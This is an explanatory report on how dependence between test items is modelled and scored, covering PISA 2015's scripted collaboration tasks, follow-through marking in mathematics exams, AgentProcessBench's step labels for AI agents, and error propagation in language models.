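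Overconfidence can lead to misclassification when one task has many more observables than the others. Suppose a test has a nine-part scenario and five separate questions, and answers follow the compensatory context table, with half of pupils having a favourable context for any one task. One pupil gets seven of the nine parts right but only one of the five questions. Under the no-context model, the chance that this pupil has high ability is 80%. The correct figure is 37%, because the pupil could easily have done well in the scenario by knowing its subject. The reassuring result from Almond and colleagues may therefore not hold for a test dominated by one long scenario.

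They also found that the cascading pattern seemed to capture dependencies that the other models missed, and recommended more research on it. A context model cannot represent the order of the steps well. For high-ability pupils in the cascading table, results on neighbouring steps correlate at about 0.34, but results on the first and third steps correlate at only 0.12. In the compensatory context table, the correlation is 0.13 for every pair of steps, however far apart they are. An analyst who fits a context model to a chain will tend to underestimate the links between neighbouring steps and overestimate the others.

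### Testlet models

The testlet model is a close relative of the compensatory context pattern and has a simpler formula. Bradlow, Wainer and Wang proposed it in 1999 for groups of questions such as the reading comprehension section of the SAT, the US college admissions test, according to *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013). It adds one random effect, $u_t$, for each person on each testlet $t$. In the version given by Noventa and colleagues, the probability of success is

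$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{b_i + u_t - \theta}}.$$

A positive $u_t$ makes every question in the testlet harder for that person, and a negative one makes them easier. Without the random effect, someone whose ability equals the difficulty of the questions has a 50% chance of answering each correctly. If $u_t$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, that chance becomes 27% or 73%, and any two answers in the testlet have a correlation of 0.21. In this example, the person's knowledge of a reading passage produces a correlation close to the usual threshold for concern, even though no answer affects another.

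Like both context patterns, the testlet model represents shared context, but it uses a continuous scale where the ETS networks used levels. In this form, it shifts all the questions in a testlet by the same amount. Bifactor models are more general and can let the extra factor affect some questions more than others. *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) points out that both kinds of model require the analyst to know in advance which questions belong together. This is easy to know with a reading passage, but Skuza's PISA results suggest that it will not always be easy.

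### Spray and Ackerman's Markov model

Spray and Ackerman (1987) modeled chains of questions well before the ETS study, in *The Effect of Item Response Dependency on Trait or Ability Dimensionality*. They start from three geometry questions about one diagram, where each answer helps with the next. They treat the sequence as a Markov process, in which the chance of success on a question depends on ability and the result of the previous question, but not on earlier results.

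Let $P$ be a person's chance of success on a question asked by itself. The model has two weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each between 0 and 1:

| Previous answer | Chance of a right answer | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | $\alpha P$ | $1 - \alpha P$ |
| Right | $1 - \beta(1 - P)$ | $\beta(1 - P)$ |

If both weights are 1, the previous answer makes no difference. If both are 0, every answer in the sequence repeats the first. A low $\alpha$ makes it hard to recover from an error, and a low $\beta$ makes it easy to continue a run of correct answers.

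Two weights let an analyst separate the harm done by an error from the help given by a success. In the three-step example earlier, the chance of success was 0.8 after a right step and 0.2 after a wrong one. One explanation is pure error contamination, where the person would succeed 80% of the time on a fresh question and an error cuts that to 20%, a quarter of the fresh rate ($\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 1$). Another is that the fresh rate is only 50%, and success helps as much as failure hurts ($\alpha = \beta = 0.4$). The results of the chain alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a tester would need to give people the later step separately, from a clean start.

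Spray and Ackerman simulated 12 sets of answers, each from 1,000 people taking a 50-question test. Two sets had no dependence. The others had one or two chains of between two and eight questions. The researchers then estimated everyone's ability with a program that assumed local independence, and compared the estimates with the true values. Five of the sets show the pattern, with errors measured in standard deviations of ability:

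| Linked questions | α | β | Average error | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −0.009 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.003 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.051 | 0.257 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.017 | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.130 | 0.280 |

Spray and Ackerman conclude that the program generally underestimated ability when answers were dependent. Their figures suggest that the size of the underestimate varied mainly with the kind of dependence. Where success helped as much as failure hurt, the average error stayed close to zero, even when all six answers in a chain were identical. The clear underestimates came from chains in which errors hurt more than successes helped. In the five-question chain, a person with an even chance on each question would expect 2.5 points without contamination but only about 1.4 with it. Every kind of chain made individual estimates less accurate.

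With mild dependence, the errors were hardly worse than with no dependence, because the chain was a small part of a long test. Spray and Ackerman were more worried about adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers and may estimate ability from only a few questions.

Their simulations also suggest a way to find chains using principal component analysis, which identifies the main patterns of variation that questions share. All the questions contributed to a first pattern, which reflected ability. Linked questions also shared a second pattern, which was visible even in mild cases where the test as a whole still seemed to measure a single ability. An analyst who relies on the overall fit indices that Han examined could miss a link that would show up in the individual questions.

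### Later models of direct links

Later researchers have developed the idea that one answer can affect another in several directions. The Markov network in the 2017 paper on diagnostic models connects questions directly and estimates the connections from the answers, so the analyst doesn't have to specify the groups beforehand. The connections have no direction, so the model can show that two steps go together, but the analyst needs knowledge of the task to tell which one affects the other.

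Noventa, Spoto and colleagues (2018), in *On a Generalization of Local Independence in Item Response Theory*, extended the definition of local independence to cover questions that are prerequisites for others. Their 2026 paper uses the sums 2 + 3 and 1/2 + 1/3 as an example. The model assumes that nobody can master the fractions without mastering the whole numbers, which leaves three states of knowledge: neither sum, only the easier one, or both. A pupil may still get only the fractions right, but the model attributes this to a lucky guess on the fractions or a slip on the whole numbers. The approach suits a step that is impossible without the one before, while the cascading pattern and the Markov model with intermediate weights better suit a step that an earlier error only makes harder.

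The prerequisite model needs a fair amount of the right kind of data. Each question can have four parameters (discrimination, difficulty, guessing and slipping), but the answers to two questions give only three independent proportions. Noventa and colleagues calculate that an analyst working from pairs of questions needs at least four of them, and that even this may not be enough for some models.

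The 2026 paper also connects Spray and Ackerman's model with surface dependence, which arises when two questions are nearly the same. A person answers the second question independently with some probability and otherwise repeats the result of the first. This is the Markov model with equal weights. If $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, for example, the person answers independently 20% of the time and repeats the previous result the other 80%. Error contamination usually has unequal weights, so a model of surface dependence would be a poor choice for it.

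Uglanova describes dynamic Bayesian networks, which divide a task into time segments, follow a student's successive attempts, and can be used to give feedback during the test. She also covers posterior predictive checking, in which the analyst simulates new answers from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. In 2012, Rupp and colleagues used this method with Q3 to trace dependence between observables in an assessment of computer-network skills. The method can take hours to run, and it is more likely to miss a real fault in the model than to report a false one. Little research has examined how well it works for dynamic networks.

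## PISA 2015 collaborative problem solving: convergence points and rescue items

PISA's 2015 test of collaborative problem solving was designed to prevent dependence while the pupil was still working, rather than leave it all to statistical models afterwards. When a pupil made a poor choice, scripted teammates steered the conversation back to where a good choice would have led. This kept most mistakes from carrying over to later questions, but in a few places the steering created dependence, which statisticians then had to remove.

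About 125,000 pupils in 52 countries and economies took the test, according to the OECD's *How does PISA measure students’ ability to collaborate?* (2017). Each pupil worked alone at a computer with one or more simulated teammates, known as computer agents. Part of the screen showed a chat in which the pupil picked from a list of replies, usually four. The rest showed the problem, such as a map or a scorecard, where the pupil sometimes had to click something. *Collaborative problem-solving design in large-scale assessments* (He, 2023) reports that the final test had six units with 117 separately scored items. Each unit was one continuing scenario, with an average of nearly 20 scored choices in a row.

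In the Xandar unit, for example, the pupil joins a team in a quiz about an invented country. Early on, a teammate wants to start straight away, and the pupil earns credit for suggesting that they discuss strategy first. The OECD's *CPS Xandar scoring guide* gives this item a difficulty of 502, on a scale where the average score is 500 and about two-thirds of pupils in OECD countries score between 400 and 600.

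### Convergence points

A convergence point is a place in a task that every path reaches, with the same information and the same state of the problem. In The Visit, a released unit, the pupil and three teammates, George, Rachel and Brad, plan a welcome for students from abroad. George asks where to start. The pupil can suggest asking the teacher, voting on the three available outings, thinking it over and checking back later, or discussing what makes a good visit. Only the last earns credit, and it leads directly to the next step. After any of the other three, Rachel says that they need to decide soon and suggests talking about what the site should be like, which leads to the same next step. A wrong reply therefore only loses the pupil a point and adds one message to the chat.

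He calls the stretch between two convergence points a segment. This one is simple, meaning it contains a single scored item. Graesser, Kuo and Liao (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving in Assessments of Collaborative Problem Solving*, describe how the scripts made the transitions look natural. A teammate might announce a decision and move on, or an outside event, such as news that a visitor has to go home at once, might change the subject.

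In the three-step example from the first section, convergence points would let every step begin from a correct state. The expected score would rise from 2.09 to 2.40, and the steps would no longer be correlated.

A pupil who is bored or has misunderstood the scenario will still be bored or confused after a convergence point resets the problem, so dependence from shared context can persist through any number of resets. Pupils may also learn from the rescue message. Rachel's suggestion is close to the reply that would have earned credit, so pupils who chose badly immediately see a better move, and some may use it later.

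In Xandar, one item asks pupils to propose dividing the quiz questions among the team, and its difficulty is 524. The next item, with a difficulty of only 434, gives credit for suggesting that each member take one subject. By then the script has had the team agree to split the work, and the OECD describes the second item as simply confirming and slightly extending that agreement. A pupil who would never have thought of splitting the work can still get the second item right. The item is a fair test of the later skill, but a correct answer is not evidence that the pupil could have come up with the idea alone.

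### The second chance at the airport

Later in The Visit, one of the visitors, Zheng, needs to get to the airport. The best reply tells the team that the pupil is at school and asks where the others are. It earns full credit and leads straight to the convergence point.

A pupil who instead asks what happened to Zheng's host family gets a second chance. Rachel says she doesn't know, then asks whether the pupil is at school. Four new replies appear, one of which gives the pupil's location and earns partial credit. The other two replies to the first question both try to pass the problem to Rachel. If the pupil picks either, the conversation continues to the convergence point and the pupil never sees the second question.

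He calls the second question, which gives the pupil a scored chance to recover, a "rescue" item. Rachel's remark in the simple segment was also a rescue in the general sense, since it put the pupil back on a workable path, but it carried no points. Guessing earns little credit on the rescue item because a pupil clicking at random has a 25% chance of full credit and about a 6% chance of partial credit.

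The segment measures recovery from only one mistake, and the choice of that mistake is more debatable. A pupil who asks about the host family is at least gathering information, and the question gives Rachel a natural reason to ask one back. The other two wrong replies offer no such opening, but some of the pupils who chose them might have told Rachel their location if she had asked.

A "bonus" item in another segment of The Visit works the opposite way. Only pupils who answer one question correctly get a further question worth another point. This design is the most extreme form of error contamination, because an early error makes a later point impossible.

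### How the rescue created a negative correlation

The rescue item solved one problem but caused another, because no pupil could score on both questions. Pupils with full credit on the first question never saw the second, so they scored 0 on it. Pupils who earned the point on the second had all scored 0 on the first.

Suppose that 50% of pupils score 2 on the first question and 0 on the second, 15% score 0 and then 1, and 35% score 0 on both. The average scores are 1 and 0.15, and their product is always zero, so the covariance is $0 - 1 \times 0.15 = -0.15$. The standard deviations are 1 and about 0.357. The correlation is therefore

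$$\frac{-0.15}{1 \times 0.357} \approx -0.42.$$

Differences in ability normally raise the correlations between items that are meant to measure the same skill. A clearly negative correlation between two such items is therefore a sign that something else connects them, in this case the branching of the script.

The harm goes beyond an odd-looking statistic. Suppose the same invented pupils form two equal groups, one of high ability and one of low. Of every 100 high-ability pupils, 70 answer correctly at once and 15 get the second chance, of whom 12 take it. Of every 100 low-ability pupils, 30 answer correctly at once and 36 get the second chance, of whom 18 take it. Combining the groups gives the 50%, 15% and 35% above.

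High-ability pupils who get a second chance succeed 80% of the time, compared with 50% for low-ability pupils. But only 12% of all high-ability pupils earn the rescue point, compared with 18% of low-ability pupils, because most high-ability pupils never need the second chance. A model that treats the two items as separate and scores an unseen item as wrong will therefore count earning the rescue point as evidence of low ability.

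The next table shows the probability that a pupil has high ability, given the path the pupil took. The first column of percentages is correct for these pupils. The others show what a scorer would calculate under three treatments of the scores.

| Path | Correct probability | Separate items, unseen counted as 0 | Separate items, unseen left out | One composite item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at once | 70% | 71% | 70% | 70% |
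| Wrong, then right | 40% | 22% | 41% | 40% |
| Wrong twice | 14% | 32% | 15% | 26% |
| Wrong, no second chance | 31% | 32% | 30% | 26% |

Counting unseen items as 0 puts a pupil who recovered below one who failed twice, which is plainly unfair.

### One score for the whole path

The designers dealt with the dependence between the two choices by treating the whole airport segment as a single composite item. A path through the best first reply scores 2, a path through the successful second chance scores 1, and every other path scores 0. Pupils earn the same points as before, but the segment now enters the model as one item with three ordered outcomes, with no assumption about how the two choices inside it are related.

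For items like this, PISA used the generalised partial credit model, set out in the OECD's *Scaling PISA data* (2017). It can be written as the odds of getting a score of $k$ and not the score just below it:

$$\frac{P(k \mid \theta)}{P(k-1 \mid \theta)} = e^{D\alpha(\theta - \beta + d_k)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the pupil's ability, $\beta$ is the item's overall difficulty, and $\alpha$ is how sharply the item separates strong pupils from weak ones. The term $d_k$ adjusts how hard each score is to reach, and $D$ is a fixed scaling constant. When an item has only two possible scores, the model becomes the Rasch model with an added $\alpha$.

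The composite puts the invented pupils in a sensible order, but another treatment in the table, leaving unseen items out of the calculation, is more informative. It comes closer to the correct probabilities because it still distinguishes a pupil who failed twice from one who had no second chance. He mentions this option but rejects it because, he says, it ran counter to the aim of assessing skill from the reply to the first prompt. Fairness is another argument against it. If two pupils answer the first question wrongly and only one gets an extra question, which that pupil also fails, leaving out unseen items gives the pupil who had the extra chance a lower estimate. The composite gives both pupils 0.

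The designers, including He, kept the bonus items separate because they saw little risk of a negative correlation. A positive correlation can be just as troublesome because it makes a test look more precise than it is. If 60% of pupils pass the first question and 70% of those pass the bonus, marking the bonus wrong for pupils who never saw it gives a correlation of about 0.69 between the two items.

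Pupils in the chat cannot skip a choice, so an item goes unanswered only when the pupil's path does not include it. The OECD says that such gaps do not reflect skill and treats the items as never administered. In He's account of rescue items, however, an unseen item scored 0. The two can probably be reconciled, because everyone has a score for a rescue segment once it is a composite, so the OECD's rule matters only for items that remained separate. For a bonus item, the rule means that only pupils who passed the first question count, which removes the automatic link between the two items.

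### From 188 items to 117

The field trial, a smaller run before the main survey, had seven units and 188 items. Path analysis showed dependence in two units, 101 and 105, where the different routes through the chat had produced negative correlations between residuals. (The OECD used the residuals from Yen's Q3, each divided by its standard deviation.) Statisticians merged 38 items from these units into 14 composites of up to seven items each, which reduced the total to 164 items.

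Scores on unit 101 also correlated less strongly with scores on the other groups of units (0.69 to 0.73) than those groups' scores did with one another (0.76 to 0.81). A bifactor model, which gives each unit its own trait alongside general ability, fitted the field-trial answers better than a model with one ability. The OECD attributed this mainly to unit 101 and dropped the unit.

The Visit was probably that unit. It has the rescue structure that caused trouble in units 101 and 105. Unit 105 stayed in the main survey, and the OECD released Xandar from that survey. If The Visit was that unit, the best public example of a rescue item comes from a unit that partly measured something specific to itself. It is not possible to tell from the published correlations whether the rescues, the unit's length or its subject caused this.

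For the main survey, the OECD selected 134 of the 164 items and checked the residuals again, using data from 31 countries. Several pairs of items had strongly correlated residuals. These correlations were mostly positive and between items close to each other, and the pattern was similar across countries. Merging 22 of these items into nine composites reduced the total to 121. Four items were then dropped because of technical faults, too few responses in one category, or a weak relation to the total score, leaving 117.

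These later merges suggest that convergence points did not remove all dependence between neighbouring items. Some of the merged items may have been bonus pairs or other choices within one segment, where no convergence point separated them. Others may have shared a topic or a habit of the same teammate. The designers couldn't tell from the script alone which items would be independent, so they had to look at students' answers.

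Multi-step tasks do not always have this effect. The OECD checked 99 new science items in the same survey, including simulations with several steps, and found no local dependence that needed treatment.

### How well the final scale fitted

After the merges, the OECD repeated the check with 42 countries, including the original 31, and found no strongly correlated pairs. This supports treating the remaining items as separate, but it is weaker evidence about the merges themselves, because the check can't measure a correlation between two items that have been combined into one.

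The OECD also looked for a second dimension by applying principal component analysis to the residuals. The largest component accounted for an average of 6.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.4% to 13.9% across countries. The ten largest together accounted for an average of 32.5%. The OECD concluded that no second dimension was needed because the largest component did not stand out from the rest.

That is a reasonable argument against one large extra trait, but it doesn't rule out several small ones, such as one for each unit. If the 121 residuals were unrelated, each pattern would account for about 0.8% in a very large sample. Part of the excess must come from sampling error and from each pupil answering only some of the items, so it is hard to say how much real dependence was left.

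Weak dependence could still matter with so few scenarios. At a residual correlation of 0.05, the nearly 20 items in an average unit would provide only about as much information as 10 independent items. A correlation that small would be hard to see in the OECD's plots, whose colour scale runs from −1 to 1.

The scale was largely comparable between countries, which matters because the survey's main purpose is to compare education systems. The same item parameters worked across countries and languages in 95% of cases, so the OECD had to make relatively few national adjustments, although this doesn't establish whether the scores measure collaboration.

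### Scripted teammates and human ones

Graesser and colleagues defend the scripts on measurement grounds. The test was meant to cover 12 skills, formed by crossing three kinds of collaboration with four stages of problem solving. In a free conversation, a pupil might never get the chance to show some of them, and a pupil with an uncooperative partner would get a score that reflected the partner's behaviour. Scripts also let each pupil meet several different kinds of teammate in about an hour. Free chat would have been impractical too, because someone would have had to analyse open conversations in dozens of languages.

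Language models have weakened that last argument. He suggested in 2023 that they might offer another way to run conversation-based tests. They would not weaken the first, because a freely generated conversation can still drift from the skills the test needs to cover, so a designer who used a language model as a teammate would still have to decide where the conversation must converge.

Herborn and colleagues (2020) note in *The assessment of collaborative problem solving in PISA 2015* that critics sometimes regard computer agents as poor substitutes for natural collaboration. The OECD commissioned a study of whether agents can replace humans, and reported that pupils responded to an agent in much the same way as to a human who could choose only from a small set of replies. Pupils' scores also agreed well with their teachers' opinions of how well they collaborated. Among pupils who then did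 two tasks face to face, talking freely, performance with the agent predicted performance with the human moderately well.

In the first comparison, the human partner was almost as constrained as the agent, so the result shows that pupils behave similarly whether a person or the agent picks the scripted replies, but not whether the script changes how they behave. The face-to-face tasks are a better test of that, and there the relationship was only moderate. None of the three comparisons isolates the effect of the rescues, which would require some pupils to do the same task without them.

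Shaw and Child (2017), in *Utilising technology in the assessment of collaboration*, compared the tasks with a list of features they consider essential to collaboration. They found that the tasks did require pupils to pool information and negotiate. Their main objections are to the listed replies and the predetermined solution. Because the replies are listed, pupils only have to recognise an idea rather than come up with one. The task looks open-ended to the pupil, but its designer has already chosen the best path. The agents also have nothing at stake, so the team cannot share an outcome as a human team does.

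Choosing from a list is easier than composing a reply, but it let the OECD score every choice the same way in every language. The agent shares no outcome with the student and has nothing to gain, which may sometimes make the measurement less distorted. Shaw and Child acknowledge earlier work suggesting that competition can distort tasks between humans.

They also worry that pupils might choose whichever reply sounds most collaborative, because they know what the test is for. Xandar was partly built to defeat that strategy, and a pupil who always used it would get two of the items wrong. In the first, the correct reply is to claim the last remaining subject, geography, and the OECD says the item is harder because this does not sound collaborative. In the second, someone answers a geography question before the pupil can, and the pupil has to remind the team to keep to the subjects they chose.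 That item has a difficulty of 992, far above what nearly all pupils could be expected to manage.

### What a team that always recovers leaves out

He reports that the log files, which record actions and times, suggested that pupils were unlikely to notice the convergence points or their teammates' rescues, and that the structure had little effect on how they worked through the scenario. That removes the worry that pupils would stop trying once they saw that mistakes had no consequences. The evidence is indirect, though, because a pupil who noticed and didn't care might produce the same log as one who didn't notice.

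The larger drawback is that the test cannot measure how a bad decision affects a team. In The Visit, a pupil who tries to hand Zheng's problem to Rachel loses the points for that segment, but the scenario continues as if the pupil had been helpful. Outside a test, the visitor might miss the flight. Some teamwork mistakes are trivial and others ruin the project, but between convergence points the script makes them all equally harmless to the group. Only the points that the designers assign can reflect how serious a mistake is.

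The scripts test whether pupils notice and repair problems caused by others, as the geography item shows. They are weaker at testing whether pupils repair their own mistakes, because a teammate usually does that for them. A rescue item is a partial exception, since the pupil has to give the right reply the second time. But Rachel still prompts for the missing information, and the pupil does not have to discover that anything went wrong.

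Zehner (2019) reports that 21% of German pupils scored at or below the lowest described level, twice the share in Japan. Pupils at that level can help solve a simple problem with support from their team. In the test they always had such support, and their teams reached the end of each scenario just as the strongest pupils' teams did. The 21% therefore reflects the choices pupils made along the way, not how often a team that depended on them would have failed.

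Designers could estimate the size of that drawback by withholding the rescue from a random sample of pupils and comparing their results on the later items with those of the other pupils. In a survey with few scenarios and little time, this would lose too much evidence. Pupils without a rescue might reach a state in which most of the remaining items made no sense, and their answers would then be poor evidence of the skills those items were meant to measure. PISA's designers wanted evidence on all 12 skills from every scenario they could fit into the hour, and for that purpose guaranteed recovery was probably the better choice.

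## Follow-through marks in examinations and step labels in AgentProcessBench

PISA's collaboration test had a scripted teammate to put candidates back on track, but a written examination does not. Candidates who get the first part of a calculation wrong usually carry the wrong number into the next part. Examiners can limit the resulting loss of marks through follow-through scoring, which accepts a later answer if it is worked out correctly from the wrong number.

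The International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics* (2019), a set of specimen papers for its school diploma, instructs examiners to award follow-through marks when a candidate uses a wrong answer from one part correctly in a later part. The candidate usually has to show working. Cambridge International calls this "error carried forward". According to its *Science mark scheme terms for teachers*, the aim is to avoid penalising a learner more than once for one mistake, and examiners may apply it only to marks that the mark scheme labels "e.c.f."

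The International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics* (2025), a more recent marking scheme, includes a simple example. Candidates work out how many terms are zero or more in a sequence that starts at 394 and falls by 6 each time. The correct answer is 66, but for a candidate who wrongly gave 400 as the starting value, the expected answer is 67.

### A tangent line marked two ways

*Authoring quick start 6*, a guide to STACK, which marks mathematics by computer, uses a three-part question about the curve $y = x^3 - 2x^2 + x$. Candidates differentiate the expression, evaluate the derivative at $x = 2$, and then find the equation of the tangent at that point.

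Suppose each part is worth one mark, and two candidates both forget the final 1 in the derivative. Candidate A makes no other mistake. She substitutes 2 into $3x^2 - 4x$ to get a slope of 4, then finds the line with that slope through (2, 2), which is $y = 4x - 6$. Candidate B also miscalculates the slope and then forgets to make the line pass through the point.

| Part | Correct answer | Candidate A | Candidate B | Strict marks (A, B) | Follow-through marks (A, B) |
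|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Derivative | $3x^2 - 4x + 1$ | $3x^2 - 4x$ | $3x^2 - 4x$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2. Slope | 5 | 4 | 28 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3. Tangent | $5x - 8$ | $4x - 6$ | $28x$ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Total | | | | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

Strict marking gives both candidates zero, although one made a single slip and the other made three mistakes. Follow-through marking separates them.

Follow-through marking can also remove the dependence between steps. If a wrong value is as easy to work with as a right one, this marking changes the scores in the three-step chain from the first section just as convergence points would.

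How many marks a candidate recovers after an error can depend on how the question is divided into parts. The International Baccalaureate awards separate marks for method and accuracy. After an error, a candidate can still earn method marks within the same part, but no further accuracy marks for work that uses the error. Suppose each stage of the tangent question carries one mark of each kind. For the same work, Candidate A would get five marks out of six if the stages were separate parts, but three if the question were a single part.

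### Recomputing the expected answer

An examiner can follow a candidate's working, but a computer needs a rule for what later answer to expect after an earlier mistake. Numbas' *Adaptive marking based on answers to other question parts* describes one for Numbas, another system for computer-marked mathematics. The question's author stores each intermediate result as a variable. When a student submits a later part, the program replaces the relevant variable with the student's earlier answer, recalculates everything that depends on it, and marks the submission against the result. For candidate A, replacing the derivative changes the expected slope from 5 to 4, and replacing the slope changes the expected tangent to $4x - 6$.

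STACK also awards follow-through marks, using two tests. For part 2, the first test checks whether the slope equals the student's own derivative evaluated at 2, and a student who fails it gets no marks. If the student passes, the second test checks whether the derivative was right. A student who passes both gets full marks, and the teacher decides how much to give a student who passes only the first.

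Under these two tests, a student who gets the derivative wrong but enters the correct slope of 5 gets no marks for the slope, because 5 does not follow from the earlier answer. The International Baccalaureate would normally award those marks unless the question said "hence", which requires the earlier result. According to Numbas' *Adaptive marking*, the question's author can either always require consistency with the earlier answer or have the program also mark the slope without substituting that answer and keep the better score.

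The method also works when the earlier answer is a measurement with no single correct value, such as a student's laboratory reading. The Mystery Plants task could in principle have used a similar method and scored each pupil's explanation against the results from that pupil's own trays. If the trays had produced usable data, this would have shown whether pupils with a faulty experiment could still reason from their results.

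### When examiners withhold the marks

An error can make later work trivial. A candidate who gives 0 as the derivative in the tangent question will get a slope of 0 and the tangent $y = 2$. Both answers follow correctly from the error but require almost no mathematics. The International Baccalaureate tells examiners to award fewer marks in such cases, after considering what each mark was for. A program that only recalculates would award both marks. According to Numbas, students could exploit such recalculation by choosing an earlier answer that makes the next part easy. One alternative is for the question's author to list expected errors and carry forward only those.

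If an error leads to an impossible value, such as a probability greater than 1, the International Baccalaureate withholds the mark for the final answer. In one question from 2025, candidates find the value of $x$ that gives the shortest time, where $x$ must be at least 1. Candidates whose faulty derivative gives a value below 1 get no follow-through marks for it, presumably because they should have noticed that something was wrong.

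The hardest cases are errors that change what the question tests. Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026) requires markers to read everything after an error, but to give marks for that work only if it is about as difficult as the intended solution. One four-mark question asks candidates to solve $\log_2 x + \log_2(x+2) = 3$. They should combine the logarithms, rewrite the equation as $x(x+2) = 2^3$, rearrange it as $x^2 + 2x - 8 = 0$, and solve it to get $x = 2$.

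A candidate who takes $2^3$ to be 6 loses one mark and can earn the other three by solving $x^2 + 2x - 6 = 0$ correctly. Another candidate who reaches the right quadratic through invalid work with logarithms gets only one mark. The first candidate can score higher despite the wrong answer because the last two marks require an equation derived using the rules of logarithms, and a candidate who bypasses those rules is answering an easier question about quadratics.

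The first candidate's equation is harder than the intended one. The correct quadratic factorises neatly, while the wrong one has the solution $\sqrt{7} - 1$, and calculators are not allowed. An early error can therefore still affect later marks, even under generous follow-through marking.

Examiners sometimes use a form of rescue instead. In a "show that" question, they print the result that candidates must derive, so those who fail to derive it can still use it in the next part. The International Baccalaureate gives no follow-through marks to candidates who continue with their own wrong result rather than the printed one.

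All these rules require someone to work out what should follow from a wrong answer. Numbas explicitly requires the author to write the later answer as a function of the earlier one; otherwise, the computer cannot mark the method. For a tangent, that function is one line of algebra. No comparable formula exists for an AI agent that has searched the wrong websites or changed the wrong files, so people or other models have to judge its later steps.

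### AgentProcessBench's rule for steps after an error

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people judge each step an agent took, using a rule that is almost the opposite of follow-through marking. They took 200 tasks from four existing benchmarks, which cover multi-step factual questions, web research, sequences of tool calls and customer service conversations. Five models attempted each task, producing 1,000 rollouts with 8,509 steps in total, where a step is one message from the agent.

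Each step gets one of three labels. A step scores +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as following a valid link to a missing page. A step scores −1 if it is wrong or harmful, as when the agent misreads a tool's output, invents evidence or repeats a failed action without changing anything important.

After an error, every later step that depends on it also scores −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to a part of the task that the mistake does not affect. The correction scores +1. Candidate A's three answers would all score −1 under this rule. If the candidate had noticed the missing 1 in part 2 and corrected it, the labels would have been −1, +1 and +1.

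Two trained annotators labelled each rollout independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.767, implying that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53% of steps. The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models. A separate group labelled 100 rollouts without those suggestions and agreed with the original labels on about 84% of steps. The suggestions may have had some influence, but the annotators did not simply copy them, since each model agreed with the final labels on only 67% to 72% of steps.

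The rule probably helps annotators agree, because once they agree on the first error, many of the later labels follow automatically. It also makes the labels locally dependent by design. A run of ten −1s may reflect a single mistake, so the 8,509 labels provide far fewer than 8,509 independent pieces of evidence about the agents.

In failed rollouts, between 32% and 65% of steps were labelled wrong, depending on the benchmark. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that failures come from an accumulation of mistakes, but their labelling rule could produce the same percentages from one early mistake per rollout. In two of the four benchmarks, a large share of first errors came at the first step.

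The rule can also make a weak agent look better than a persistent one. Suppose two agents make the same mistake at step 3 and never correct it. One gives up after step 4, so half of its steps are correct. The other keeps working until step 12, so only a sixth are. Something similar happened with the smallest of the five models, which completed the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps because it tended to stop early.

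### Finding the first error

Fan and colleagues also tested how well 20 language models could reproduce the human labels. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, matched 81.6% of step labels but agreed with the annotators on the first error in only 65.8% of rollouts. The weakest model did so in 37.5%. These figures include rollouts in which neither the model nor the annotators found an error, so a model that never reported an error would still get some credit.

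The labelling rule partly explains the gap between the two measures. If the first error in a 12-step rollout is at step 4 and a model places it at step 5, the model can still get 11 of the 12 labels right. But it has located the first error at the wrong step, which matters to a developer trying to fix the agent.

In the longest quarter of rollouts from each benchmark, models' accuracy on step labels fell by about 4 to 13 points, and their accuracy on the first error fell by about 11 to 22 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that when errors cascade, it is easier to see that a late step is wrong than to trace the problem back to where it started. Models also tended to give too many +1 labels, which would lead them to miss early errors that look harmless.

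### Skill given the inputs, or contribution to the goal

Follow-through marking credits a later step for the skill it shows given its inputs, whereas AgentProcessBench labels the step by its contribution to the goal. Suppose a customer service agent misreads a booking date, correctly applies the refund policy to the wrong date, and pays the customer. An examiner using follow-through would credit the refund decision because the agent understood the policy. Under the AgentProcessBench rule, the decision would score −1 because the customer was not entitled to the refund.

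The second view suits Fan and colleagues' purpose. They point out that a mathematician can often go back and fix an error, while an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file. A company deciding whether to trust the agent with refunds needs to know about the lost money. A developer deciding what to improve would learn more from follow-through marks, which show that the agent has trouble with dates and not with the policy. Benchmarks that give agents partial credit also have to choose between these two views.

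In one experiment, Fan and colleagues directly compared their usual rule for labelling steps with judging each step independently, which is closer to follow-through. A model labelled the steps in eight attempts at each research question, and a selection procedure used those labels and the model's verdict on each whole attempt to choose one attempt. With independent judgements, the share of correct choices fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for one model and from 58.5% to 52.8% for another, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% for a third.

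The published percentages are all consistent with a set of 53 questions. If that is the size of the set, the changes are seven fewer, three fewer and two more correct choices. This is weak evidence for carrying errors forward when the aim is to pick a successful attempt. Picking a successful attempt is a question about contribution, so the comparison has little bearing on which rule better measures an agent's skill at each step.

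## Planting errors in a language model's history: the long-horizon execution experiment

AgentProcessBench's annotators had to judge whether each later step depended on an earlier error. An experimenter can test this directly by writing errors into a model's history and checking whether its next step is less accurate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) did this with a long but simple addition task. Models that answered without first reasoning made more mistakes when their history contained more wrong answers, even though those answers didn't make the next sum harder.

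### The running-total task

The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the result. In one example, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the first total is 57. Adding "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) then brings the total to −39.

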